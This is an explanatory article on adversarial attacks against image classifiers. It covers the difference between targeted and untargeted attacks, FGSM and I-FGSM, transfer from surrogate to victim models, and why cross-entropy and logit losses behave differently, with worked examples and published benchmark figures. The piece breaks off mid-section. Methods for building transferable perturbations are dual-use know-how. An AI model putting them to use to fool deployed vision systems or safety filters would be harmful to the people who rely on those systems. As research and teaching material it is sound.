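# Gradient manipulation in targeted and untargeted adversarial attacks

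## What are targeted and untargeted attacks, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes a picture so slightly that a person notices little or nothing, but the classifier mislabels it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the GoogLeNet classifier labelled the result a gibbon. The pattern changed each pixel value by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

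An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any label other than the true one. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the specific label the attacker chose in advance. If the model labels the panda "gibbon", an untargeted attack has succeeded, but a targeted attack aiming for "school bus" has failed.

An attacker needs the model's gradient to compute such a pattern, but often does not have it. Attackers usually compute the pattern on a different model instead and hope that it also works on the intended one. If it does, the attack transfers. Plain attacks transfer badly, so researchers have proposed dozens of ways to modify the gradient to improve transfer, including momentum and variance tuning. They designed most of these for untargeted attacks. A modification that helps untargeted attacks may not help targeted ones, even though the formulas for the two goals differ by little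 more than a minus sign and a label.

### The classifier and its gradient

To a classifier, an image is a long list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 of them, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. From these the network computes one score per class, called a logit, and its label is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

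$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The cross-entropy loss for a label $y$ is $J(x, y) = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives $y$ on input $x$. The loss is close to zero when $p_y$ is near one, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero.

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss on labelled pictures. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the same loss with respect to the image. The gradient, $\nabla_x J$, has one entry for each of the image's 150,528 numbers, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes all the entries in a single pass.

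### Both goals as optimisation problems

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, state the goals as conditions on the classifier's output $f$. The altered image $x'$ must stay close to the original $x$, and it must satisfy $f(x') \neq y$ for an untargeted attack or $f(x') = t$ for a targeted one, where $y$ is the true label and $t$ the chosen one. A yes-or-no condition has no useful gradient, so attackers optimise the loss in its place:

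$$\text{untargeted:}\quad \max_{x'} J(x', y) \qquad\qquad \text{targeted:}\quad \min_{x'} J(x', t)$$

$$\text{both subject to}\quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The constraint means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Papers usually write the limit on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 16/255 allows a value of 100 on the 0 to 255 scale to become anything from 84 to 116.

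The loss is only a proxy for the attack's goal. With $K$ classes, an untargeted attack can succeed once the true label's probability drops below one half, and it is certain to have succeeded below $1/K$. A targeted attack can succeed only once the chosen label's probability passes $1/K$, and it is certain to have succeeded above one half. These thresholds are far apart on ImageNet, the 1,000-class photograph collection used in most of this research. For example, an untargeted attack can succeed while the true label still has a probability of 0.4, if another label has reached 0.41.

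### FGSM and I-FGSM

Suppose the loss were exactly linear in the pixel values. Each value would then add to the loss independently of the others, and the best move under a per-pixel limit would be to push every value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction helps. Only the sign of each gradient entry would matter. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced and which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives for both goals:

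$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)) \qquad\qquad x' = x - \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, t))$$

The untargeted form, on the left, climbs the loss of the true label, and the targeted form descends the loss of the chosen one.

The same linear reasoning explains why changes too small to notice can have a large effect. If a linear score has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, the sign step shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the size of the image, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. With 150,528 inputs, weights that all have magnitude 0.001, and a limit of 16/255 (about 0.063), the score moves by about 9.4. If the attacker chose each sign at random instead, the changes would mostly cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.02.

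Real networks are not linear over such distances. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small sign steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. This is the basic iterative attack, I-FGSM:

$$x'_0 = x, \qquad x'_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x'_k + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x'_k, y))\right\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The targeted version replaces $y$ with $t$ and the plus with a minus. Clipping, also called projection, moves any value that has changed by more than the limit to the nearest permitted value, and also keeps values between 0 and 255. With a limit of 16, a pixel value of 250 can move between 234 and 255. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) still formalises the standard transfer attack as a series of projected sign steps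 on the surrogate's loss.

### A worked example

Take a classifier with three classes and a picture of a cat. The logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox, and the softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is simple: it is the list of probabilities, with one subtracted from the entry of the label in question. So the two attacks push the logits in these directions:

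| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit at the start | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Untargeted push, away from cat | −0.16 | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Targeted push, towards fox | −0.84 | −0.11 | +0.96 |

The untargeted push lowers the score for cat and raises the scores for the wrong labels in proportion to their current probabilities, so most of the increase goes to dog, the runner-up. The targeted push raises only the score for fox and lowers all the others, including dog, even though a dog prediction would count as a success for the untargeted attack.

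Suppose the attacker could move the logits directly, in very small steps, and recompute the push each time. Under the untargeted attack, dog catches up with cat when the logits reach about (2.88, 2.88, 1.24), and fox has hardly moved. Under the targeted attack, fox catches up with cat at about (2.66, 1.68, 2.66). The straight-line distance from the starting logits is about 1.4 units for the untargeted attack and 2.2 for the targeted one. An untargeted attack only has to lower the original class's score until the nearest competitor overtakes it, while a targeted attack has to raise the score of a particular class that the model may have found almost no evidence for.

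Kurakin and colleagues saw the same thing on ImageNet, where untargeted attacks tended to produce what they called "uninteresting misclassifications", such as one breed of sled dog for another. To get more striking errors, they targeted the label to which the network gave the lowest probability for the picture, so a dog might be classified as an aeroplane.

An attacker can change the logits only by changing the pixels. The gradient on the image is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual logits, and the weights are the derivatives just described. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) uses this decomposition to explain a failure of the untargeted attack. When the network gives the true label a probability very near one, all the weights are close to zero, and rounding in the computer can make the gradient exactly zero.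 A sign step can amplify a tiny gradient, but it leaves a zero gradient at zero. On one classifier of small images, the gradient was zero at almost every pixel, and the attack failed until the logits were divided by a constant.

### Surrogate, victim and transfer

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the gradients of the model under attack, and I-FGSM rarely fails. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses gradients from a surrogate model to make the image, then tries the finished image on a different model, the victim. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes the strict version of this setting, in which the attacker has no access to the victim's weights or gradients and cannot query it while building the attack. Like many others, that paper calls the victim the "target model", but the term is unrelated to targeted attacks.

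An untargeted attack transfers if the victim gives any wrong label, even if the surrogate gave a different wrong label. A targeted attack transfers only if the victim gives the chosen label, so an image can pass the untargeted test but fail the targeted one. Liu and colleagues sent targeted images built on the VGG-16 network to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service. They judged subjectively that 57% of the images received labels irrelevant to the true content, but only 2% received labels close to the chosen one.

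Attacks probably transfer between models because the models have similar decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where a model's answer changes. Liu and colleagues plotted the boundaries of five ImageNet networks around one picture and found that they lined up well, although the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to each other.

An attack that is better optimised on the surrogate does not always transfer better. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred attacks in the same set-up, usually with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Untargeted I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images and VGG-16 on 36.5%. The cruder FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% but VGG-16 on 54.6%, and it beat I-FGSM on all seven of the other undefended models.

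*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes this as underfitting and overfitting. FGSM underfits the surrogate because it wrongly assumes that the loss is linear over the whole distance. I-FGSM overfits because it greedily follows the surrogate's gradient at every step and ends up at a local maximum of the loss specific to that network. In the paper's untargeted tests with Inception v3 as the surrogate, taking many steps instead of one raised the success rate on Inception v3 from 72.3% to 100% but lowered it on Inception v4 from 28.2% to 22.8%. The pattern has exceptions, such as transfer from Inception v4 to Inception v3, where I-FGSM succeeded slightly more often than FGSM (35.8% against 32.7%).

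One plot by Liu and colleagues shows what overfitting might look like. The region where VGG-16 recognised the image correctly contained a small hole where it did not, and the other networks had no such hole. An attack that lands in the hole fools VGG-16 but not the others. The plot covers only one image and one flat slice through a space of very many dimensions, so it doesn't show how common such holes are.

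Part of FGSM's advantage may also come from making larger changes to the image. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full limit, while I-FGSM moves a pixel that far only if its gradient keeps pointing the same way, so its total change is often smaller. Liu and colleagues compared single-step and many-step untargeted attacks with the average size of the change held nearly equal, although their versions did not use the sign of the gradient. The single-step images still transferred about as well, and clearly better when they were made using GoogLeNet. ResNet-152 correctly recognised 25% of those images, compared with 39% of the many-step ones. The size of the change therefore probably doesn't explain all of FGSM's advantage.

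### Where a method can intervene

If the raw gradient fits the surrogate too closely, the remedy is to follow something else. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts the iterative methods by which of four parts of the I-FGSM step they alter.

| Part of the step | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient update | How gradients from several steps or nearby points combine before the sign | Momentum, variance tuning |
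| Input | The copy of the image on which the network computes the gradient | Input diversity, which randomly resizes and pads the image |
| Loss | The function that the attacker differentiates | The logit loss, minus the logit of the chosen label |
| Surrogate | The network itself, or the route by which the gradient travels back through it | Extra weight on gradients that pass through a network's shortcut connections |

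*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) identifies much the same four groups. Wang and colleagues add two more groups. Ensemble attacks use several surrogates at once, and generation-based attacks train a separate network to produce the perturbation, so they fall largely outside the step-by-step scheme.

The four parts are separate, so an attacker can change several at once, and most strong attacks do. The boundaries between the parts are less clear than they look in the table. Variance tuning averages gradients over randomly shifted copies of the image, so Zhao and colleagues classify it as an input change, while Wang and colleagues classify it as a gradient method. Whether "gradient methods" beat "input methods" therefore depends partly on how the attacks are classified.

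### The usual test

Most comparisons use the ImageNet-compatible dataset, 1,000 pictures from a contest that Google Brain organised in 2017. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) explains that the organisers collected photographs absent from public datasets, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. Each picture also comes with a target label, so everyone running a targeted attack can aim at the same labels. The contest drew its limit on the change to each pixel at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255. Later work has mostly used the largest, 16/255.

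The 2026 benchmark follows these conventions. It shrinks the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels and applies a limit of 16/255 with steps of 1.6/255. Untargeted attacks run for 10 steps and targeted attacks for 300, because targeted attacks keep improving for much longer. Ten steps add up to 16/255, so in the untargeted runs a pixel reaches the limit only if all ten steps move it in the same direction, and the projection onto the limit hardly matters. In the targeted runs, 300 steps could move a pixel thirty times that far, so the projection is needed to keep it within the limit.

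The victim models are seven undefended networks and five defences. Three of the undefended networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) are convolutional, like ResNet-50. The other four (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) are vision transformers, a more recent design built around attention. The defences include DiffPure, which uses a generative model to clean the image before classification, and a network trained on adversarial images.

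Several habits of counting affect how the numbers read:

- The averages in the benchmark include the surrogate. For untargeted attacks they put FGSM at 30.3% and I-FGSM at 27.7%, which looks close. Without the ResNet-50 column the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%.
- Wang and colleagues divide by all the images, whereas the fooling rate that Gu and colleagues define counts only images that already fooled the surrogate. For I-FGSM the two hardly differ. For FGSM, the fooling rate would discard half the images.
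- An untargeted success rate includes pictures that the victim would have got wrong anyway. Against the adversarially trained network, every gradient method in the benchmark scores between 39.7% and 49.7%, from plain I-FGSM to the most elaborate, which suggests that a good part of the figure is ordinary error. A targeted rate has almost no such floor, since an ordinary error seldom happens to be the chosen label.
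- The benchmark builds most attacks outside the gradient category on top of momentum. Its untargeted figure for input diversity, for instance, is a figure for input diversity and momentum together, and the fair baseline for it is momentum's 38.3%, not the 27.7% of I-FGSM.

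## Why does a chosen label transfer less often than any wrong label?

An attacker who has the gradients of an undefended model can usually make it output either a chosen label or any wrong one. Liu and colleagues ran many-step attacks on five ImageNet networks, using 100 pictures that all five classified correctly and target labels far in meaning from the true ones. Both attacks succeeded on every picture against the network that supplied the gradients. On the other four networks, the untargeted images succeeded 61% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair of networks, and the targeted images 0% to 4%. Raising the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value from about 23 to about 31, on a scale of 0 to 255, still left the targeted rate at 5% or less.

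Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so some gap is expected, but its size needs explaining. The cleanest way to measure the gap is to score the same images both ways. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang et al., 2020) did this for undefended ImageNet networks. Each attack aimed for a random label under the usual perturbation limit of 16/255, and the paper counted only images that both surrogate and victim had classified correctly beforehand. With a targeted momentum attack, the victims gave some wrong label on 44% to 49% of the images and the chosen label on 1.3% to 2.9%, so only about 3% to 7% of their errors matched the attacker's target.

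### Aiming at a label to find any error

White-box attacks do not always succeed on defended models, and a targeted attack can work better even when any wrong label would do. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested this with two attacks, APGD and FAB. APGD is an iterative attack with momentum that sets its own step size. It was run on the DLR loss, which divides the difference between the true label's logit and the highest other logit by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits, so that a defence cannot weaken the gradient by rescaling its logits. FAB searches for the smallest change to the input that causes an error.

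The untargeted version of each attack had five random restarts. The targeted version ran once toward each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the original picture. On models for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 10 and 100 classes), the model classified fewer pictures correctly under the targeted version in 35 of 36 cases for APGD and 29 of 32 for FAB. Most of the differences were a few percentage points or less, but one CIFAR-10 defence had 48.4% accuracy under untargeted APGD and 35.9% under targeted APGD. On MNIST (handwritten digits), the untargeted versions mostly did better.

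Targeting a specific class probably helps because an untargeted loss like DLR pushes towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest. In the worked example, the untargeted attack pushed the cat picture mostly towards dog. If some permitted change makes the model answer "fox" but none makes it answer "dog", the untargeted attack can use all its steps on dog and miss the error that a run targeting fox would find. Some of the advantage may also come from running more searches, nine instead of five. Targeting also makes FAB practical with 1,000 classes, where the untargeted version takes too much computation because it needs the gradient of every class at every step.

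AutoAttack, the test suite that Croce and Hein published with these results, therefore combined targeted APGD and targeted FAB, each aimed at nine labels, with an untargeted APGD on the cross-entropy loss and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. A picture counted as broken if any of the four attacks made the model give any wrong label. "Targeted" here describes only how an attack searches, so AutoAttack's results are not evidence that chosen labels transfer easily.

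### What lies beyond the boundary

The decision boundaries that Liu and colleagues plotted, which lined up well across the five networks, mark the edge of the region where each network gives the true label. They also plotted the labels outside that region. Far from the original picture, these labels differed from one network to the next, even among three ResNets that differ mainly in depth. An untargeted attack only has to cross the edge, which the networks roughly share, but a targeted attack also depends on which labels lie beyond it.

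The plots cover a two-dimensional slice of the input space through one image, with the gradient of VGG-16 as one axis. No network gave more than 21 different labels in the slice, about 2% of the 1,000 available. This helps explain why targeted attacks that take a single step along the gradient reached the chosen label only about 1% of the time, even in the white-box case, where they were tested on the network that supplied the gradient. Such an attack can only move along a line, and most labels do not occur on that line.

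In another slice, which ran towards a targeted image built on four networks at once, the fifth network did have a region with the chosen label. That region had almost the same centre as the regions of the other four but was much smaller. An attacker can miss such a small region and still land well outside the true label's region.

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) addresses the same problem in attacks that use a surrogate to guide the search against a victim that returns only labels. In the targeted case, a direction that leads to the chosen label in the victim may lead to a different label in the surrogate. The method therefore replaces the chosen label in the surrogate with whatever wrong label lies at about the right distance.

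*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr et al., 2017) estimates that the perturbations that fool a model span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant fraction of it. According to the paper, spaces with more dimensions are more likely to intersect. The perturbations that produce one particular label are only a subset of those that produce an error, so by the same reasoning two models' subsets should overlap less often. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that two accurate classifiers must share some fooling perturbations if a certain kind of generative model describes the data. The theorem covers errors of any kind, and it guarantees only that shared perturbations exist, not that an attacker can find them with one model's gradients.

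### How many wrong labels are within reach?

The simplest explanation for the gap is that an untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed with any of 999 labels, while a targeted attack can succeed with only one. This explanation has some merit, because a victim model can misclassify a picture even when the perturbation wasn't computed on a surrogate. When Liu and colleagues added random noise of about the same size as their perturbations, the five networks misclassified 14% to 33% of the pictures, but never as the chosen label.

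In the momentum attack that Inkawhich and colleagues tested, about 3% to 7% of the victim's errors fell on the chosen label. That is at least 28 times the 0.1% it would receive if the errors were spread evenly over all the wrong labels. So the perturbations carry some information about the target to the victim, even though they usually fail to produce the target label.

The errors are also very unevenly spread across the wrong labels. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) used seven networks and a generous limit of 38/255 to collect 289,244 adversarial images that had fooled a model other than the one used to make them. For 71% of these images, the wrong label was already among the five most likely labels for the unaltered picture. One of those five is the true label, so most of the errors fell on just four of the 999 possible wrong labels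 for each picture. About 85% of the images made from dog pictures were classified as another kind of dog, although dogs make up only 13% of the labels.

An untargeted attack mostly succeeds through a handful of labels to which the victim model already gave fairly high probability, and a randomly chosen target is seldom one of them. The untargeted attack's advantage is therefore smaller than the ratio of 999 wrong labels to one target suggests.

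The gap should narrow with fewer classes, and one set of measurements is consistent with this. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained 100 victim models with the same design and training data as the surrogate, so only the random starting weights differed. For each altered image, they computed the share of victims it fooled, which they call its expected transfer. They counted a transfer as "targeted" when the victim gave the same wrong label as the surrogate, which is slightly different from the usual test, where the label is fixed in advance.

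| Dataset (ten classes each) | Mean expected transfer, any wrong label | Mean expected transfer, same wrong label as the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

On CIFAR-10, nearly two thirds of the victims' errors matched the surrogate's, and on MNIST a quarter did, compared with the one in nine expected by chance. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues used untargeted single-step images built on VGG-16 and found that when two networks both erred, they gave the same wrong label only 13% to 35% of the time. The comparison is loose, because the attacks differ and the ImageNet networks differ in design as well as in starting weights.

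Transfer also depends heavily on the picture. For untargeted attacks on MNIST, expected transfer had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all the altered images, but only 0.02, on average, among 100 different perturbations of the same picture. Most pictures hardly transferred at all, and a few transferred to most victims. Katzir and Elovici also repeated the CIFAR-10 attack with a second surrogate that differed only in its starting weights. Among images that fooled at least one victim with at least one surrogate, the two surrogates led to the same outcome in 27% of cases for any wrong label and 14% for a matching label. Chance differences in training seem to affect whether a label transfers even more than whether an error does, although rarer successes would overlap less in any case.

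### The rank of the target

If a chosen label transferred less often only because it is one of many wrong labels, it would not matter which one the attacker chose. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) tested this by ranking all 1,000 ImageNet labels by the probability the model assigned them for the original picture, then targeting labels progressively further down the list. Each attack ran for 300 steps and combined momentum, input diversity and gradient smoothing. The table gives the targeted transfer rates in percent for the cross-entropy loss and for the logit loss, which raises the chosen label's score directly.

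| Rank of the chosen label | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 800th | 1000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 83.8 | 81.3 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 65.1 | 52.8 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 89.9 | 76.7 | 49.7 | 43.1 | 37.0 | 25.1 |

Every column has one acceptable label, so the number of acceptable labels cannot explain the fall in success. The target label's initial rank matters a great deal. Targeting the second-ranked label is close to an untargeted attack, which tends to move toward that label, and it succeeds on most pictures. A random target has an average rank of around 500, and the cross-entropy attack succeeds less than half as often with random targets as with second-ranked ones.

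Still, the logit-loss attack succeeded on more than half of the pictures even when the target was the least likely label. Between the second most likely label and the least likely one, the success rate falls by 31 points with the logit loss and 65 with cross-entropy. Much of the apparent difficulty of distant labels must therefore come from the loss rather than the models. The main text does not name the surrogate and victim models for this experiment, so the figures are better compared with each other than with transfer rates from elsewhere.

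### Gradients that point in different directions

Another explanation concerns the direction of the attack. If the victim's loss is roughly linear near the picture, a step along the surrogate's gradient changes that loss in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. The cosine is 1 when the gradients are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. Liu and colleagues found average cosines of only 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of their ImageNet networks. Yet untargeted images made with a single step along one network's gradient fooled the others 75% to 93% of the time.

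Even this weak alignment could account for a good part of untargeted transfer. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.003, so cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 are about four to fifteen times what chance would give. (The factor is smaller if neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients.) The attacks also make large changes to the picture. With a cosine of 0.02, a typical change of 23 per pixel value along the surrogate's gradient has the same effect on the victim as a change of 0.46 along the victim's own gradient. White-box untargeted attacks in the same paper fooled their own network on every picture with changes of 1.2 to 1.6, and may not have needed that much. This comparison treats the networks as linear, which real networks are not over such distances.

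The same weak alignment would help a targeted attack less, because it has to move the victim's logits further and towards one particular class. This would explain the gap even if the gradients agree equally well for both goals. It remains a conjecture because the paper gives only one cosine for each pair of networks, not one for each goal.

Researchers have tested the effect of gradient alignment directly by training networks to have it or lack it. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) used 16 pairs of small MNIST networks. The median transfer rate was about 92% in pairs trained to have parallel gradients and about 17% in pairs trained to have perpendicular ones. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) trained a VGG-16 to have gradients misaligned with those of ordinary networks. Attacks from every other network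 tested fooled this version less often than the normal one. Alignment clearly matters for transfer in general, but neither experiment settles whether it explains why a chosen label transfers less often than any wrong label.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) gives a theoretical argument about targeted attacks on models that process both images and text. It compares two ways of computing the surrogate's gradient. If one of them agrees better with the victim's gradient, then a single, sufficiently small step along it brings the victim closer to the target. This result is hard to dispute, but it assumes the better agreement instead of explaining it.

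### Features that models share

Zhao, Liu and Larson propose that a targeted attack transfers only if it adds robust features of the chosen class, while an untargeted attack can transfer by just disturbing brittle features. Networks rely partly on both kinds. Robust features include shapes that people also recognise, and brittle features are fine patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse. Different models should learn the same robust features.

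Their main evidence comes from attacks with no limit on the size of the change. Starting from random noise and targeting random labels, they obtained images that visibly resembled the chosen class. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the logit loss, DenseNet-121 classified 84.1% of these images as the chosen class, and VGG-16 classified 74.2% that way. They also built a single perturbation for each class, starting from a plain grey image and staying within the limit of 16/255, and added it to 1,000 different pictures. The perturbations built for VGG-16 produced the chosen label 65.9% of the time. A pattern that works on so many unrelated pictures cannot depend on the quirks of one picture, so it must contain something of the class itself. These results show that successful targeted perturbations can contain recognisable features, but they don't show that such features are necessary.

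A better test is to focus an attack on shared features and see whether this helps targeted or untargeted transfer. Inkawhich and colleagues suspected that a network's middle layers represent classes in a way many models share, and that its last layers adapt this representation to the particular network. They trained small classifiers to recognise each class from the signals in a middle layer, then altered the image until that layer's signals looked like the chosen class and unlike the original picture. The transfer rates below are percentages for the same images under both tests.

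| Surrogate and victim | Any error: momentum attack | Any error: middle-layer attack | Chosen label: momentum attack | Chosen label: middle-layer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-19 | 48.6 | 81.2 | 1.4 | 29.0 |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 45.5 | 81.7 | 2.2 | 30.9 |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 44.3 | 82.6 | 2.9 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-19 | 46.7 | 78.9 | 1.3 | 15.9 |

The targeted rate rose by a factor of 8 to 21, while the rate of any error less than doubled. This supports the claim less strongly than it appears to, because a rate that starts near 50% cannot do much more than double. In percentage points, the rate of any error rose more in all four cases. The middle-layer attack raised both rates, and which one it raised more depends on whether the increase is measured as a ratio or in percentage points.

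Building an image on several surrogates at once also favours whatever the models have in common. Liu and colleagues built targeted images on four networks together and tested them on the fifth. Between 11% and 46% received the chosen label, compared with 5% or less of images of about the same strength built on one network. Attacks on ensembles were the first to make chosen labels transfer in large numbers on ImageNet, and they did so without changing the goal.

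Untargeted attacks can succeed with brittle features, but they also benefit from features that models share. *Defense That Attacks* found that surrogates trained to resist attacks produce images that lower other models' accuracy more, and traced this to the surrogates' reliance on whole objects instead of local textures. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks transfer better from robust models to ordinary ones than the reverse, and attributes this to robust models' sensitivity to compact, meaningful areas of the image. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), smooth, large-scale perturbations transferred well to both convolutional networks and vision transformers, which the paper attributes to features that the two designs share.

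*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes the surrogate's gradient as a mixture of a part that other models share and a part specific to the surrogate. The surrogate-specific part lies mostly in fine, high-frequency patterns and builds up over repeated sign steps. It reduces transfer for both kinds of attack, but probably more for targeted ones, because a perturbation that affects the victim model in an unintended way can still cause an error but will rarely produce the chosen label.

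### A study that seems to find no gap

*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) reports the same mean success rate, 0.87, for targeted and untargeted attacks across 20 networks. These attacks were tested on the network they were built on, where other studies also find little difference between the two types, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that targeted attacks transfer less often.

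Their transfer results are stranger, because two of the attacks succeeded more often when targeted. Images from PGD, which is essentially I-FGSM, often with a random start, had a mean success rate of 75% when targeted and 46% when untargeted. For FGSM, the rates were 83% and 64%. For the other attacks they ran both ways, the targeted and untargeted rates were within a point of each other, at 89% to 93%. If success meant that the victim gave the chosen label, these results would contradict almost everything above. In particular, the 83% rate for targeted FGSM would be hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' finding that targeted single-step attacks almost never reach the chosen label, even on the network used to create the images.

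The paper defines a targeted attack in the usual way but never defines success, and it names neither the dataset nor the limit on the perturbation. Most of the attacks also did better after transfer than the 87% average on their own networks, the reverse of the normal pattern. The text gives 75% as the lowest success rate of transferred untargeted PGD on any network, which is impossible if the mean is 46%. Most likely, any wrong label counted as success for both kinds of attack, and the successes perhaps included pictures that the victim network would have misclassified anyway. In that case, the study compares two ways of causing errors, and its figures do not measure how often a chosen label transfers.

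## Why do targeted attacks need a different loss and more steps?

Once a targeted attack has reached its label on the surrogate, the cross-entropy loss is close to zero, and so is its gradient. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2020) argued that this is a main reason why targeted attacks transfer badly. Several replacement losses have since improved transfer, and the simplest raises the targeted success rate from 42.6% to 72.5% on one common pair of models. But the shrinking gradient is at best part of the reason for poor transfer, because I-FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which stays the same however small the entry is.

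### How hard each loss pushes

Written in terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss for a chosen label $t$ is

$$J = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_t} = -(1 - p_t), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_j} = p_j \quad (j \neq t)$$

A targeted attack lowers this loss, which pushes the chosen label's logit up with strength $1 - p_t$ and each rival's logit down with strength $p_j$. Both pushes fade as $p_t$ approaches one. An untargeted attack raises the loss of the true label $y$, which pushes that label's logit down with strength $1 - p_y$. This push is weak at first, because $p_y$ is close to one, and gets stronger as the attack lowers $p_y$.

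The logit loss is $-z_t$. Its derivative is $-1$ with respect to the chosen label's logit and zero with respect to all the others, throughout the attack. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao et al.) gives both derivations and recommends the logit loss for this reason.

In the earlier example, the logits for cat, dog and fox start at 4, 2 and 1, and the attacker wants "fox". The table tracks the logits as the cross-entropy attack changes them directly, and lists the push from each loss at each point.

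| Stage | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Probability of fox | Cross-entropy push | Logit-loss push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 2, 1 | 0.04 | −0.84, −0.11, +0.96 | 0, 0, +1 |
| Fox level with cat | 2.66, 1.68, 2.66 | 0.42 | −0.42, −0.16, +0.58 | 0, 0, +1 |
| Much later | 0.7, 0.5, 5.9 | 0.99 | −0.0055, −0.0045, +0.0099 | 0, 0, +1 |

The push on fox falls to about a hundredth of its starting value. In the untargeted attack on the same picture, the push on cat grows from an initial 0.16 to 0.54 by the time dog is as likely as cat.

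In this example, cross-entropy reaches a first success sooner than the logit loss. It raises fox and lowers cat at the same time, so their logits are equal after the attack has moved about 2.2 units. The logit loss leaves cat at 4 and has to raise fox by 3 units. Any advantage of the logit loss must come later, after the surrogate already gives the chosen label.

### The sign step removes the size

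The gradient on the image combines the pushes on all the logits. For cross-entropy it can be written as a size times a direction:

$$\nabla_x J = -(1 - p_t)\Big[\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{j \neq t} q_j \nabla_x z_j\Big], \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $q_j$ is rival $j$'s share of the probability that the chosen label doesn't have, so the shares add up to one. The shrinking factor $1 - p_t$ multiplies every pixel's gradient entry equally, so the sign step discards it. Momentum doesn't bring the factor back, because the usual version divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values before adding it to the running total. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* that under sign steps, only the direction of the push on the logits matters, not its scale.

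Li and colleagues argued that because momentum normalises the gradient, a weak, late gradient counts for as much as a strong one, while the accumulated past gradients dominate the sum. Successive perturbations then become nearly parallel, which they called "noise curing". They argued that this does no harm to an untargeted attack, which only has to move away from the true label, but that it stops a targeted attack from reaching a particular label.

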